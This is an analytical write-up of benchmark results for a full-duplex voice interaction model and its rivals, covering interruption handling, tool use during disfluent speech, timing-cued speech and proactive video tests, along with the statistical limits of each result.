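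Gemini ignored 99% of the user's remarks to other people but responded to 70% of the background speech, even though the background voice was quieter, more muffled and not the user's. If it had been filtering by loudness or by voice, we'd expect the reverse. Lin and colleagues don't explain this, but it suggests that ignoring irrelevant speech may involve more than one skill.

No system in the 2025 tests was good at both responding to interruptions and resuming after speech not addressed to it. The two that responded to more than 70% of interruptions, GPT-4o Realtime and Freeze-Omni, resumed speaking after at most a quarter of remarks meant for someone else and at most a quarter of background speech.

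A full-duplex model can keep talking while it listens to the first few words of overlapping speech, which may help it decide whether to stop. TML-Interaction-Small could listen to "Wait, can I do this" for two or three micro-turns, or 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, before stopping. If the user said only "mm-hmm", they would have finished by then, and the model would have kept talking without a break. In a turn-based system, the detector makes this decision.

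Moshi is also full-duplex, but it did worst of the five systems. After 92% of backchannels, such as a user murmuring "mm-hmm" to encourage it, Moshi either said something irrelevant or went silent.

Training data probably explains part of this. Lu and colleagues point out in their survey that much of the public data for training full-duplex models consists of phone calls between two people, which contain no third voice. One newer collection, from the HumDial challenge, was designed to include such cases, but part of its training set has only about 120 examples of third-party speech and none of users talking to someone else. A company with the money to record or synthesise thousands of hours of these situations could have a large advantage on v1.5. *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* lists training data among the things Thinking Machines hasn't disclosed, so outsiders can't tell whether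 its lead comes from the micro-turn design, better data or both.

### What the recordings and the judge miss

Synthetic speech is easy to control but tidier than real speech. People who interrupt often raise their voice, stumble, or start speaking and then stop. In v1.5, the user's voice stays the same, and each kind of distant speech has its own fixed set of audio effects. A model might learn to recognise the effects instead of working out who the speaker is addressing, and it would then do worse in real use than on the test.

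The user's speech is recorded, so it also can't adapt to what the model does. A real person would normally repeat "wait" more loudly if it had no effect, or say "go on" if a murmured "mm-hmm" stopped the assistant. Version 1.5 therefore captures the model's first reaction but not how the two sides sort out a misunderstanding. The automated examiner in version 2 does react, but Lu and colleagues note that it follows a script.

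Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o judge only the text so that the model's voice couldn't influence the label. The labels therefore miss anything a transcript leaves out. GPT-4o Realtime got the label "resume" for 70% of the backchannels, but its average stop latency there was 0.21 seconds and its average response latency was 1.32 seconds. In many of those clips, the user would have heard the assistant stop at "mm-hmm", stay silent for a second or so, and continue where it left off. The transcript would look the same if the assistant had never stopped. An average based only on the labels would miss this difference, and the lab doesn't say whether its average includes anything else.

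Sorting responses from a transcript is also error-prone. *Continue, Adapt, or Yield* (Lu, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort responses to overlapping speech into three categories from timed transcripts. The model's labels matched a human reviewer's on 76% of the 142 responses that could be compared. Those categories differ from v1.5's and are sometimes harder to separate, so GPT-4o may well do better on the v1.5 labels. Still, even a 10% error rate could move a score by several points.

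The same study raises a more basic problem with v1.5, which has one right answer for each scenario even though people don't always respond the same way. The researchers took 300 moments from unscripted English conversations in which a listener spoke over the speaker, and looked at what the speaker did next. The results below are for the backchannels and interruptions in their main comparison.

| What the listener did | Speaker carried on unchanged | Speaker adapted while keeping the turn | Speaker gave up the turn |
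|---|---|---|---|
| Backchannel (81 cases) | 71.6% | 23.5% | 4.9% |
| Interruption (61 cases) | 14.8% | 45.9% | 39.3% |

Human speakers gave way to 39.3% of interruptions. More often they answered or acknowledged the other person without giving up their turn, for example by saying "yes, in the microwave too" and continuing their explanation. The study argues that benchmarks that treat prompt yielding as correct would count most of this behaviour as failure.

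This criticism is only partly fair to v1.5. A speaker who works the answer into an ongoing sentence has addressed the content of the interruption, so GPT-4o could well label it "respond", even though the stop latency would look bad. The study's interruptions also include failed attempts, which lowers the share of speakers who gave way. And conversation between two people differs somewhat from conversation with a voice assistant, because a user who interrupts an assistant usually wants it to stop.

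This criticism applies more strongly to full-duplex models. v1.5 has no category for a model that takes in a correction mid-sentence and keeps talking, so if TML-Interaction-Small sometimes did this, it might have received no credit. The benchmark also does not test long stretches of simultaneous speech, such as live translation. Its scores therefore barely measure one of the main abilities that Thinking Machines advertises.

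### Why v1.5 is still a sensible choice

Despite these problems, it is hard to name a better public test for this purpose. In their survey, Lu and colleagues call v1.5 the single most useful benchmark for overlapping speech, mainly because it separates the four scenarios. Many other tests check only whether a model stops when the user interrupts, so a model that stops at every sound would score very well on them. v1.5 reveals the failures of both GPT-4o Realtime and Nova Sonic.

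Lu and colleagues also consider stop latency the closest thing in a public benchmark to a test of whether a model is really listening while it talks. Their reservation about models that alternate between short chunks applies to TML-Interaction-Small, so its stop latency would be less informative than most models'. The label for each reply would help show whether the model was listening, because it can't answer the microwave question without having heard it.

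Fixed recordings also have an advantage. Every model receives the same 499 clips, so a difference in scores can't come from one model having an easier conversation partner. If the user adapted to each model, every model would have a different conversation, and comparisons would need many more trials.

*DiffuPlex* (Kim, 2026) used v1.5 in October to check whether a faster version of PersonaPlex still coped with overlapping speech. For one set of comparisons, Kim also tuned some of the system's settings on v1.5 clips, then compared those versions only on v1 so that none benefited from having seen the test. This precaution matters more as the clips get older, because a high score will mean less if developers start training on them. The clips have been public since 2025, and Lu and colleagues suggest combining them with other collections into a shared dataset for research on full-duplex models.

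The survey's main advice on reporting is to give separate results for each kind of interaction, because a single overall score hides why a system fails. Thinking Machines used the test that the survey recommends but reported only the average of its four scores. The lab presumably has the individual scores, since it needed them to calculate the average. The interruption score would be the most useful, because Nova Sonic reached a similar average in 2025 while talking over most users who tried to interrupt it.

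## Using tools while a user hesitates and self-corrects on Full-Duplex-Bench v3

Full-Duplex-Bench v3 tests whether a model can use software tools to carry out a spoken request when the user hesitates, pauses and changes their mind. TML-Interaction-Small passed 68% of the tasks with its background model switched on, 10 percentage points more than the best rival in the lab's table.

### The recordings and the tools

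The test has 100 recordings by 12 people. All the speech is real, whereas version 1.5 used synthetic voices for its overlapping speech. Lin and colleagues gave each speaker a situation and let them word the request themselves. Some are not native English speakers, and nearly all used the built-in microphone of an everyday device. Each recording ends with 30 seconds of sound from the speaker's room, which gives a slow model time to answer.

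The recordings contain five kinds of disfluency. These examples are adapted from the demo page by Lin and colleagues.

| Disfluency | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | "Search for, um, flights to, uh, Boston" | The extra sounds confuse or slow the model |
| Pause | "Book a flight to" (three seconds of silence) "New York" | The model replies too early |
| Hesitation | "Check my, uh, my, my order" | The model misreads the repeated words |
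| False start | "Find hotels in, no, find me flights to LA" | The model searches for hotels |
| Self-correction | "Book a flight to New York, actually, make that Boston" | The model books New York |

The requests cover travel, finance, housing and online shopping, and involve 11 tools. The tools are simulated on the tester's computer and return fixed answers instantly, so a slow website can't affect the timing and each task has a known set of correct calls. Easy tasks need one call, medium tasks need two, and hard tasks need several and have conflicting constraints.

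### From a spoken request to a grade

Suppose a user says, "Find me a flight on March 5 to New York, actually, make that Boston." The model should call the flight-search tool with Boston and March 5, then tell the user which flights it found. With TML-Interaction-Small, the background model handles the tool call while the interaction model talks to the user.

Thinking Machines reports two of the benchmark's scores:

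- **Pass@1** is the share of tasks in which the model makes exactly the expected tool calls, with every argument correct, on its first attempt. One missing call, extra call or wrong argument fails the task.
- **Response quality** is the share of spoken replies that GPT-4o judges to have fulfilled the request. A reply can say that the task is finished or under way, but covering two of three steps earns nothing.

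GPT-4o also checks the arguments for Pass@1. Its instructions allow variations such as "Vegas" for "Las Vegas" and numbers within 5% of the correct value. The 5% margin is strange for a finance tool, because a model could convert $1,040 instead of $1,000 and still pass.

GPT-4o rates response quality from only the intended task and a transcript of the reply, so the two scores can conflict. The outcomes below for the Boston request are invented.

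| Tool calls | Spoken reply | Pass@1 | Response quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | "I found three flights to Boston" | Pass | Good |
| New York | "I found three flights to Boston" | Fail | Probably good |
| New York, then Boston | "I found three flights to Boston" | Fail | Good |
| Boston | "I found three flights to New York" | Pass | Bad |
| Boston | None | Probably fail | Probably not counted |

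The second outcome is the worst for the user, who cannot hear the mistake. The third counts as a failure but does no harm.

Lin and colleagues say that Pass@1, in the last row, has three conditions, but they list only two, the right tools and the right arguments. The third is presumably that the model gives a spoken response, because they note that Gemini lost a possible pass when an otherwise perfect run was silent.

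However, the response quality score seems to exclude tasks where the model stayed silent. Full-Duplex-Bench v3 reports that GPT-Realtime spoke in 96 of the 100 tasks and scored 79.2%, which matches 76 good replies out of 96. Gemini Live 3.1 spoke in 78 and scored 71.8%, which matches 56 out of 78. If silence counted as a bad reply, Gemini would fall to 56%.

### The lab's scores

Thinking Machines Lab reported these results.

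| Model | Thinking setting | Response quality | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TML-Interaction-Small with background model | Instant | 82.8% | 68.0% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | xhigh | 81.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | Minimal | 80.0% | 52.0% |
| GPT-realtime-1.5 | Instant | 77.9% | 55.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-live-preview | High | 71.4% | 48.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-live-preview | Minimal | 68.5% | 48.0% |
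| Qwen 3.5 OMNI-plus-realtime | Instant | 60.0% | 50.0% |

TML-Interaction-Small is ahead on both measures, but its lead in response quality is tiny and may not be real. Its 82.8% can't come from 100 replies graded only as good or bad. It could be 82 good replies out of 99, 77 out of 93 or 72 out of 87, so the model probably gave no reply at least once. GPT-Realtime-2's 81.0% at xhigh could be 81 out of 100.

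The lead in Pass@1 is more impressive, but it's hard to say which of the two models produced it. In *Thinking Machines and interaction models*, the blogger Sean Goedecke suggests an uncharitable explanation, that attaching a strong reasoning model was an easy way to get a good v3 score. He also gives a charitable one, that any model fast enough for live conversation has to hand hard tasks to a slower one. He thinks both are probably true.

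The lab published a score for the interaction model alone on Big Bench Audio but not on v3, where one would also have helped. *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* points out that the lab has not disclosed the background model's architecture either.

Results from NVIDIA researchers partly support Goedecke's uncharitable reading. In *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models*, they ran Gemini 3.5 Flash on the v3 recordings as a turn-based model with medium thinking. It passed 65% of the tasks with a response quality of 88%. A good reasoning model that waits for the whole request can therefore come close to TML-Interaction-Small's pass rate without any skill at live conversation.

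But a strong back model isn't enough. The NVIDIA team's own two-model system passed 44% of the tasks with a 30-billion-parameter back model and 48% with a 235-billion-parameter one. Go and colleagues report 47% for Context Spanning and 28% for MoshiRAG, which also pair a full-duplex speech model with a separate language model. Different teams ran these tests, but a 20-point lead over the best of these systems is probably real. It suggests Thinking Machines has combined the two models much more effectively than other developers have.

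### How much a ten-point lead means

With only 100 tasks, chance has a large effect on the scores. If we treat the results of TML-Interaction-Small and GPT-Realtime-2 at xhigh as independent, the standard error of the difference between their pass rates is

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 100 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 100) ≈ 0.068, or 6.8 points.

The 10-point lead is therefore about 1.5 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in seven. The 16-point lead over GPT-Realtime-2 at its minimal setting is larger, at 2.3 standard errors.

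The two models' results aren't independent, because both received the same recordings. The strength of the evidence for a lead therefore depends on how many tasks one model passed and the other failed. If there were 20 such tasks, with TML-Interaction-Small passing 15 and GPT-Realtime-2 passing 5, the lead would be about 2.2 standard errors. If there were 60, split 35 to 25, it would be about 1.3. The lab would need to publish its task-by-task results to settle this.

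Having only 12 speakers adds to the uncertainty, since a model that struggles with one person's accent may fail several of that person's tasks.

A model can also pass a task once and fail it the next time. *DuplexWorld* (2026), a newer benchmark for voice agents, measures this with Pass^k, the probability that a model succeeds in all of k runs of the same task. A model that gets a request right 80% of the time has a Pass^3 of 0.8³, or about 51%. Someone who relies on an assistant to pay bills would probably care more about Pass^k than about Pass@1.

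### The benchmark authors' own run

Lin and colleagues published results for two of the same competing models in April 2026, and the NVIDIA team ran GPT-realtime again for its September study.

| Model | Tester | Response quality | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime-1.5 | Lin and colleagues | 79.2% | 60% |
| GPT-realtime-1.5 | Thinking Machines Lab | 77.9% | 55% |
| GPT-realtime (version not stated) | NVIDIA team | 74.7% | 61% |
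| Gemini Live 3.1 | Lin and colleagues | 71.8% | 54% |
| Gemini Live 3.1, minimal | Thinking Machines Lab | 68.5% | 48% |
| Gemini Live 3.1, high | Thinking Machines Lab | 71.4% | 48% |

The rivals' pass rates were 5 and 6 points lower in the lab's run than in the April one. Each gap is less than one standard error if we treat the runs as independent, so chance could easily explain both.

Differences in set-up could also explain them. Lin and colleagues connected every model through LiveKit, a framework for live voice agents, while the lab doesn't say how it connected them. The two teams may have used different turn detectors or instructions, and OpenAI or Google may have updated a model between the runs. The thinking setting is a less likely cause for Gemini, which passed 48% at both settings in the lab's test.

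If something in the lab's set-up lowered every rival's score by about 5 points, GPT-Realtime-2 at xhigh should have scored about 63%, and TML-Interaction-Small's lead would be half as large. We have no outside v3 result for GPT-Realtime-2 to check this against. GPT-realtime-1.5 scored higher than Gemini in both runs.

### The missing timing results

Version 3 also measures how long the user waits, how often the model replies and how often it talks over the user. Thinking Machines published no scores on these measures. The table gives the April results from Lin and colleagues. The cascaded system chains a speech recogniser, GPT-4o and a speech synthesiser. Ultravox is an open model that takes speech directly.

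| System | Replied | First word | Useful answer | Interrupted user | Used filler sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 78% | 3.95 s | 4.25 s | 19.2% | 31.7% |
| Grok | 94% | 5.97 s | 6.65 s | 25.5% | 44.3% |
| GPT-realtime-1.5 | 96% | 6.36 s | 6.89 s | 13.5% | 16.9% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 92% | 7.03 s | 7.26 s | 14.1% | 8.9% |
| Ultravox | 96% | 3.88 s | 8.40 s | 47.9% | 88.0% |
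| Cascaded | 100% | 8.78 s | 10.12 s | 33.0% | 26.9% |

These waits are far longer than on version 1. GPT-realtime-1.5 took 0.59 seconds to start a reply in the lab's version 1 test but more than 6 seconds on version 3, mainly because it usually calls its tools before it speaks. The simulated tools return results instantly, so a real booking site would add to the delay.

The lab's post doesn't report how long a user waits for an answer that needs a tool. TML-Interaction-Small could, for example, say "Let me check" after 0.4 seconds and still take 7 seconds to find a flight.

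The reply rate matters because a model can call tools without telling the user what it did. Gemini Live 3.1 gave no reply in 22 of the 100 tasks, though it had called tools in 86% of those. It replied in every easy task but was silent in almost half of the hard ones. A two-model system has one more way to fail like this, because the front model has to report what the back model did.

Speed can also make self-corrections harder to handle. In one recording, the user changes a destination from Rome to Milan and a date from June 1 to June 3. Gemini Live 3.1 called the flight-search tool 2.27 seconds before the user finished, and searched for Rome. Of the six systems, only GPT-realtime-1.5 made the right calls and gave a good reply. On a three-step request with no disfluency, Gemini and GPT-realtime-1.5 both got everything right, but Gemini answered in 3.92 seconds and GPT-realtime-1.5 took 9.20.

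Across all the self-correction tasks, GPT-realtime-1.5 passed 58.8% and Gemini Live 3.1 passed 35.3%. The cascaded system passed 17.6%, because its speech recogniser could finalise the first version of the request before the user corrected it.

TML-Interaction-Small keeps listening after it delegates a task, so in principle it could hear a user say "actually, make that Boston" and send the correction to the background model. This would be an advantage of the design, but the lab doesn't report a separate score for self-corrections.

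### Holding phrases and interruptions

A holding phrase such as "Let me check on that" fills the silence while a tool runs. But if the model says it while the user pauses mid-request, it interrupts the user. Lin and colleagues count an interruption whenever the model starts speaking before the user has finished.

Ultravox used a filler sentence in 88% of its replies and interrupted the user in 47.9% of cases. In the Milan recording, it cut in 1.36 seconds before the user finished speaking. It said it would update their passport number, which had nothing to do with the request. It also called its tools only after the filler, so it started talking early but was the second slowest to give a useful answer.

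The two-model system in *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* has the same pattern, with fillers in 83% to 85% of cases and interruptions in 51% to 54%. The NVIDIA team trained the system to say a holding phrase before each tool call, but they attribute most of the interruptions to other phrases, such as "Okay, I am here", which the front model tends to say when the user pauses, before it has delegated anything.

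These interruptions probably do less damage than Ultravox's, because the front model keeps listening while it speaks and the back model usually still gets the complete request. But the benchmark counts both kinds the same way, and a user trying to remember a date may find either annoying.

Go and colleagues found that Context Spanning interrupted the user even more often, in 73.7% of tasks, and that MoshiRAG did so in 58.5%. Both used fillers more than 90% of the time. Every two-model full-duplex system with published v3 timing results therefore interrupted the user in more than half of the tasks, compared with 13.5% for GPT-realtime-1.5.

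Training a model to use tools may make it more likely to speak when a user pauses. NVIDIA's front model took the turn in 68.2% of the v1 pause clips, compared with 53.2% for a version trained without tool-call data. The NVIDIA team thinks more training data with natural pauses would fix this. Thinking Machines may already have used such data, but its model could have a 68% pass rate whether it interrupted very rarely or in half the tasks.

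## Speaking on cue and reacting to video

The tests so far measure how well the model responds to something a person has just said. Thinking Machines Lab also ran five tests in which the right moment to speak depends on a clock, a word in the middle of the user's sentence, or an event in a video.

The lab gives scores for only one rival, GPT-Realtime-2 with minimal thinking, and says all the other models it tried did about the same or worse. It published the scores as charts. *Native Interaction Models*, a set of reading notes on the lab's post, lists the values.

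| Test | What the model should do | Measure | TML-Interaction-Small | GPT-Realtime-2, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSpeak | Speak at times the user has set | Correct items | 64.7% | 4.3% |
| CueSpeak | Speak on a cue while the user is talking | Correct items | 81.7% | 2.9% |
| RepCount-A | Count repeated movements aloud | Final counts within one of the truth | 35.4% | 1.3% |
| ProactiveVideoQA | Answer when the answer becomes visible | Score from 0 to 100, where silence earns 25.0 | 33.5 | 25.0 |
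| Charades | Say when an action starts and stops | Average overlap with the true interval | 32.4% | 0% |

TML-Interaction-Small is far ahead on the two audio tests. It also leads on the three video tests, but its own scores there are low.

### TimeSpeak and CueSpeak

In the lab's example of a TimeSpeak item, a user practising their breathing asks for a reminder to breathe in and out every four seconds until they say stop. A turn-based model replies once, and then nothing prompts it to speak again until the user does. For TML-Interaction-Small, four seconds is 20 micro-turns, so it could keep time by its position in the sequence, though the lab doesn't explain how it does.

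In the CueSpeak example, the user asks the model to supply the right word in the original language whenever they slip into another language. The lab wrote the CueSpeak items so that a model has to speak while the user is talking to get full marks.

Both tests use the same scoring. Each item has one expected meaning and one time window, and an LLM judge gives credit only if the reply has the right meaning and falls inside the window. Suppose a user speaking English says, "We stopped at the boulangerie and then walked along the river to my sister's flat." The French word ends at 2.0 seconds, the window closes at 4.0 and the sentence ends at 6.0. (The sentence and the times are invented.)

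| Reply | Starts at | Meaning | Timing | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bakery" | 2.6 s | Right | In the window | 1 |
| "Bakery" | 7.2 s | Right | Late | 0 |
| "Butcher's" | 2.6 s | Wrong | In the window | 0 |

We'd expect the late reply from a turn-based model with GPT-Realtime-2's average response time of 1.18 seconds. Even if it replied the instant the user stopped, it would be two seconds late. A turn-based model can therefore pass an item like this only if the user happens to pause just after the cue, so a score of 2.9% mostly reflects its turn-based interface.

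The lab doesn't state how wide the windows are, how many items each test has or which model acted as judge. The breathing example also seems inconsistent with the scoring, because it calls for a series of reminders while each item has a single expected response. If the judge checks only one reminder, a model whose timing slowly drifts could still pass.

The TimeSpeak item count is missing, but the lead would be clear even with few items. With only 30, the standard error of the difference would be about 9.5 points, so the 60.4-point lead would be more than six standard errors.

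### Three tests adapted from video research

For RepCount-A, the lab plays a spoken request to count the repetitions of an exercise, then streams the video. The score depends on the last number the model says after the second-to-last repetition. If someone does 12 push-ups, a final count of 11, 12 or 13 passes.

The scoring uses only the final count, although the lab presents this as a test of continuous tracking. A model would pass if it stayed silent for eleven push-ups and then said "twelve", but fail if it counted the first ten correctly and then stopped.

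Even with the margin of one, TML-Interaction-Small got almost two thirds of the videos wrong. Live counting is hard for people too. In *InteractionBench* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for video assistants, volunteers who followed videos as they played scored 36.8 out of 100 for correct content on tasks that required keeping track of a count or state. However, they watched different videos and had to get final counts exactly right.

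Charades asks the model to say "start" when a person begins an action and "stop" when they finish. The score is the time that the predicted and true intervals share, divided by the total time that they cover together. If someone sweeps the floor from 5 to 15 seconds and the model marks 6 to 17 seconds:

shared time = 15 − 6 = 9 seconds

total time covered = 17 − 5 = 12 seconds

score = 9 / 12 = 75%

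A live observer can't score 100% because recognising an action takes time. Someone who says both words one second late scores 82% on a ten-second action but 50% on a three-second one.

The average of 32.4% is low even allowing for this. A model would score about the same if it said both words five seconds late on every ten-second action. If a ten-second action appears in a 30-second clip, a model could also score about the same without understanding the video, by saying "start" when the clip begins and "stop" when it ends. Thinking Machines reports no such baseline, so the Charades score is weak evidence that the model recognised the actions.

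*ProactiveVideoQA* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) has 1,427 questions about web videos, first-person recordings, TV series and surveillance footage. The model gets the question at the start and has to answer during the stretch of video that shows the answer. A surveillance question might ask what crime is taking place, and the answer becomes visible when a woman puts a cup from the shelf into her bag.

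Wang and colleagues call their measure PAUC, for "proactive area under curve". During each relevant stretch, a judge (GPT-4.1 in the original work) rates everything the model has said so far as 0 for wrong, 1 for partly right or 2 for mostly right. Before the model speaks, its rating is 0.5. The score is the area under the line of ratings over time, as a percentage of the largest possible area. The lab used the default setting, which halves the model's delay before calculating the area, so lateness matters less.

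Here are some possible responses to a moment that lasts ten seconds.

| Response | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right after 4 seconds | (2 × 0.5 + 8 × 2) / 20 | 85 |
| Right after 9 seconds | (4.5 × 0.5 + 5.5 × 2) / 20 | 66 |
| None | (10 × 0.5) / 20 | 25 |
| Wrong after 4 seconds | (2 × 0.5 + 8 × 0) / 20 | 5 |

A model that stays silent therefore scores 25.0, which is exactly what GPT-Realtime-2 scored. TML-Interaction-Small scored 33.5, only 8.5 points more. If every moment were like the one in the table, it could have reached that score by answering 14% of them correctly after four seconds and staying silent for the rest, or by answering a quarter correctly and a third wrongly.

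### When the user asks aloud

QIVD also tests video understanding, but the person in the clip asks a question aloud, which gives a turn-based system the spoken cue it needs to start a reply.

| Model | Thinking setting | QIVD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 OMNI-plus-realtime | Instant | 59.0% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | xhigh | 58.2% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | Minimal | 57.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-live-preview | High | 56.1% |
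| Gemini-3.1-flash-live-preview | Minimal | 54.7% |
| TML-Interaction-Small | Instant | 54.0% |
| GPT-realtime-1.5 | Instant | 41.2% |

TML-Interaction-Small loses its advantage and comes sixth out of seven, though its 0.7-point gap to Gemini at minimal thinking is too small to mean much. GPT-4o-mini graded only a transcript of each answer, so a fast reply earned no extra points.

GPT-Realtime-2 did slightly better than TML-Interaction-Small here, so poor vision probably doesn't explain GPT-Realtime-2's near-zero scores on the other video tests. It probably saw much of what it needed but had nothing to prompt it to speak.

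The Decoder suggests that TML-Interaction-Small may be worse at fine visual detail, such as text, because it takes in images with very little preprocessing to save time. This could also have lowered its ProactiveVideoQA score, because the lab muted the videos and put the subtitles in the picture for the model to read.

### The claim that no existing model can do this

Below its charts, Thinking Machines writes that "No existing model can meaningfully perform any of these tasks." Whether this is true depends on whether "model" means the underlying model or the voice service that customers connect to. The services the lab tested start a reply when they detect that someone has stopped speaking, though an app can partly work around this.

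| Test | What stops a turn-based service | What an app could add |
|---|---|---|
| TimeSpeak | Nobody speaks at the set time | A timer that prompts the model |
| CueSpeak | The user hasn't finished speaking | Frequent checks on unfinished speech, with permission to talk over the user |
| The three video tests | Nobody speaks when the event happens | A prompt every second or so with the latest frames |

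The video-call feature in Doubao, ByteDance's consumer assistant, already works roughly like this. It sends its model a background request every few seconds, according to *JoyAI-VL-Interaction* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The feature can't react to an event until the next request, so a three-second interval could add up to three seconds of delay.

Wang and colleagues used the same method on ProactiveVideoQA in July 2025, ten months before the lab made its claim. They cut each video into two- or five-second chunks and asked ordinary models, after each chunk, whether they now had an answer. The table compares their results and some later ones with the lab's. Each number is the plain average of a system's four category scores, except for the lab's own score and the means that *SimplePro* (2026) gives for its own system and MMDuet2.

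| System | What decides when it speaks | ProactiveVideoQA score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Regular prompts | 55.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | Regular prompts | 53.4 |
| SimplePro | The system | 52.2 |
| AURA 2.0 | The model | 50.8 |
| LLaVA-OV 7B | Regular prompts | 46.8 |
| People | The viewer, who pauses the video to write | 44.4 |
| MMDuet2 | The model | 39.8 |
| JoyAI-VL-Interaction | The model | 37.0 |
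| TML-Interaction-Small | The model | 33.5 |
| No response | – | 25.0 |

The human score is low partly because people had to stop the video and type, and often did so too late.

These results contradict the lab's claim if we take it literally. GPT-4.1 and a small open model had both done much better on this task than staying silent would, and better than TML-Interaction-Small later did. *MMDuet2* describes a model that decides when to reply during a video. The lab mentions this model and several other research prototypes in a side note, where it says that they output text, so their developers didn't have to deal with speech that takes time to say and can overlap with the user's.

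This difference makes the comparison unfair to TML-Interaction-Small. The lab's model received the question as speech, had to read the subtitles from the picture, and answered aloud while the video kept playing. Text answers appear at once, and Wang and colleagues seem to have timed them by their position in the video, without counting computing time. The lab may also have averaged the categories differently, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, because weighting them by their number of expected replies would raise GPT-4.1 to about 55 and JoyAI-VL-Interaction to about 40.

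Computing time can greatly affect timing scores. Song and colleagues prompted turn-based models once per second, then replayed the results with the delays they had measured. Timing scores fell by up to 41.5 points for models reached over a commercial API, which almost never finished within the second, and by at most 7.6 points for models that answered almost every prompt within the second.

The lab's claim is fair for the voice services it tested, in their normal configuration, but "any of these tasks" is too broad. The post also gives no sign that the lab tried MiniCPM-o 4.5, an open model from February 2026 that watches, listens and speaks in real time. *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* calls it the competitor with the most similar architecture among models whose size is public.

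### Interrupting on instruction

CueSpeak gives the lab's claim its best support, because prompting a model more often doesn't give it the judgement to talk over someone at the right time. *INSTRUCT-FD* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar ability in six other systems. In each of its 912 test cases, the model gets an instruction about turn-taking, such as "interrupt if the user contradicts themselves" or "listen silently", and then hears synthetic speech that calls for that behaviour. Many conversations appear several times with different instructions, so a model can't do well by always behaving the same way.

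The table shows how often each system followed the three instructions that apply while the user is talking.

| System | Interrupt on a cue | Give backchannels | Listen silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 11.7% | 1.7% | 12.8% |
| PersonaPlex | 10.0% | 5.8% | 66.7% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 9.2% | 0.0% | 90.7% |
| Gemini Live | 5.8% | 50.0% | 72.4% |
| Freeze-Omni | 5.0% | 0.0% | 7.1% |
| MiniCPM-o | 1.7% | 12.5% | 59.6% |

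Gemini had the best overall score, 64.4%, but it interrupted correctly as often without the instruction to interrupt as with it. It also failed every case in a group that closely resembles the lab's CueSpeak example, where the user describes a word they can't remember and the model should interrupt to supply it.

The systems often failed these tests by giving a suitable reply only after the user had finished, as with the late "bakery" in the earlier example.

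Even the full-duplex models Moshi and PersonaPlex followed the instruction to interrupt in only about a tenth of cases. If CueSpeak is about as hard as these cases, 81.7% is an impressive result. But nobody outside the lab can check how hard CueSpeak is, and Tang and colleagues didn't test TML-Interaction-Small. They also left out GPT-Realtime, because its API expects the user's side to signal an interruption explicitly.

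Eleven people given the same instructions as the models correctly handled 84.1% of the cases in which the user was talking. Their task was easier than the models' because they only had to choose between a backchannel, an interruption and silence about every two seconds.

### JoyAI-VL-Interaction and the problem of false alarms

JoyAI-VL-Interaction, from the Chinese retailer JD.com, is the rival closest in purpose to TML-Interaction-Small. Yao and colleagues adopted the lab's term "interaction model" for it. Once per second, it processes the video and either speaks, stays silent or passes a hard task to a background model.

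It has about 8 billion parameters, compared with 276 billion for TML-Interaction-Small. JD.com has released the model, its training recipe and its data. The model's main input is video. Separate components turn speech into text and back, so it receives less information than TML-Interaction-Small when the cue is in someone's voice.

JD.com had people compare it with the video-call features of Doubao and Gemini in six everyday situations. The raters preferred it in 77.6% of comparisons with Doubao and 87.9% of those with Gemini, including every comparison on monitoring and alerting.

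In outside tests, JoyAI-VL-Interaction usually spoke when it should have waited or stayed silent. Song and colleagues included 69 videos in which the event the user had asked about never happens, and the model spoke during 62 of them (89.9%). *Beyond Answering* (2026), which presents the rival model AURA 2.0, reports that on another benchmark JoyAI-VL-Interaction replied too early to 94.9% of the questions that required it to wait. AURA 2.0 replied too early to only 1.3%, but gave no reply to 23.9%.

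JD.com's own comparison may be accurate. But someone who watches a fire break out will prefer the assistant that gives a warning, and won't learn how often it gives false alarms.

As far as the post describes them, the lab's five tests only include items where the model should say something. In ProactiveVideoQA, replies outside the relevant stretch of video don't count, and in RepCount-A, neither does any number the model says before the second-to-last repetition. TML-Interaction-Small's false-alarm rate is therefore unknown, and it might matter more than any of the five scores for an assistant that watches all day.

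Song and colleagues show how misleading a timing score can be when needless speech is not penalized. Their timing score gives full credit for an immediate reply and no credit for one five seconds late. A separate silence score falls with every remark that comes too soon or repeats an earlier one.

| System | Timing | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, prompted every second | 77.8 | 10.9 |
| JoyAI-VL-Interaction | 66.8 | 29.2 |
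| VideoLLM-online | 33.6 | 47.9 |

In one video, a traffic light turned green four times, and the model had to report each change. Qwen3-VL-8B caught all four changes but spoke 104 times. JoyAI-VL-Interaction spoke three times and missed three of the changes. The volunteers who watched live had a silence score of 74.7.

Regular prompts therefore give a turn-based model the chance to speak at the right time, but also chances to speak when it should stay silent. This supports the lab's view that the model itself should decide when to speak, though JoyAI-VL-Interaction does this and still decides badly. When Song and colleagues replaced the original model in JoyAI's system with Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen's silence score on a smaller set of videos was 11.0, compared with 5.9 under regular prompts.

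### Video calls

The videos in the lab's tests mostly show other people's activities. In a video call, the user's own face and gestures can also show whether the model should speak. A user who pauses is probably still thinking if they look away, but may be waiting for an answer if they look at the camera.

*VideoFDB* (Mazumdar, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use such signals, with 237 clips from real two-person video calls. The researchers ran each system with the video and again with only the sound. A language model rated each response from 0 to 5 on fluency, conversational flow and use of what was visible.

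| System | Overall, with video | Overall, sound only |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.20 | – |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 3.40 | 3.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 2.84 | 3.03 |
| GPT-realtime | 2.75 | 2.97 |

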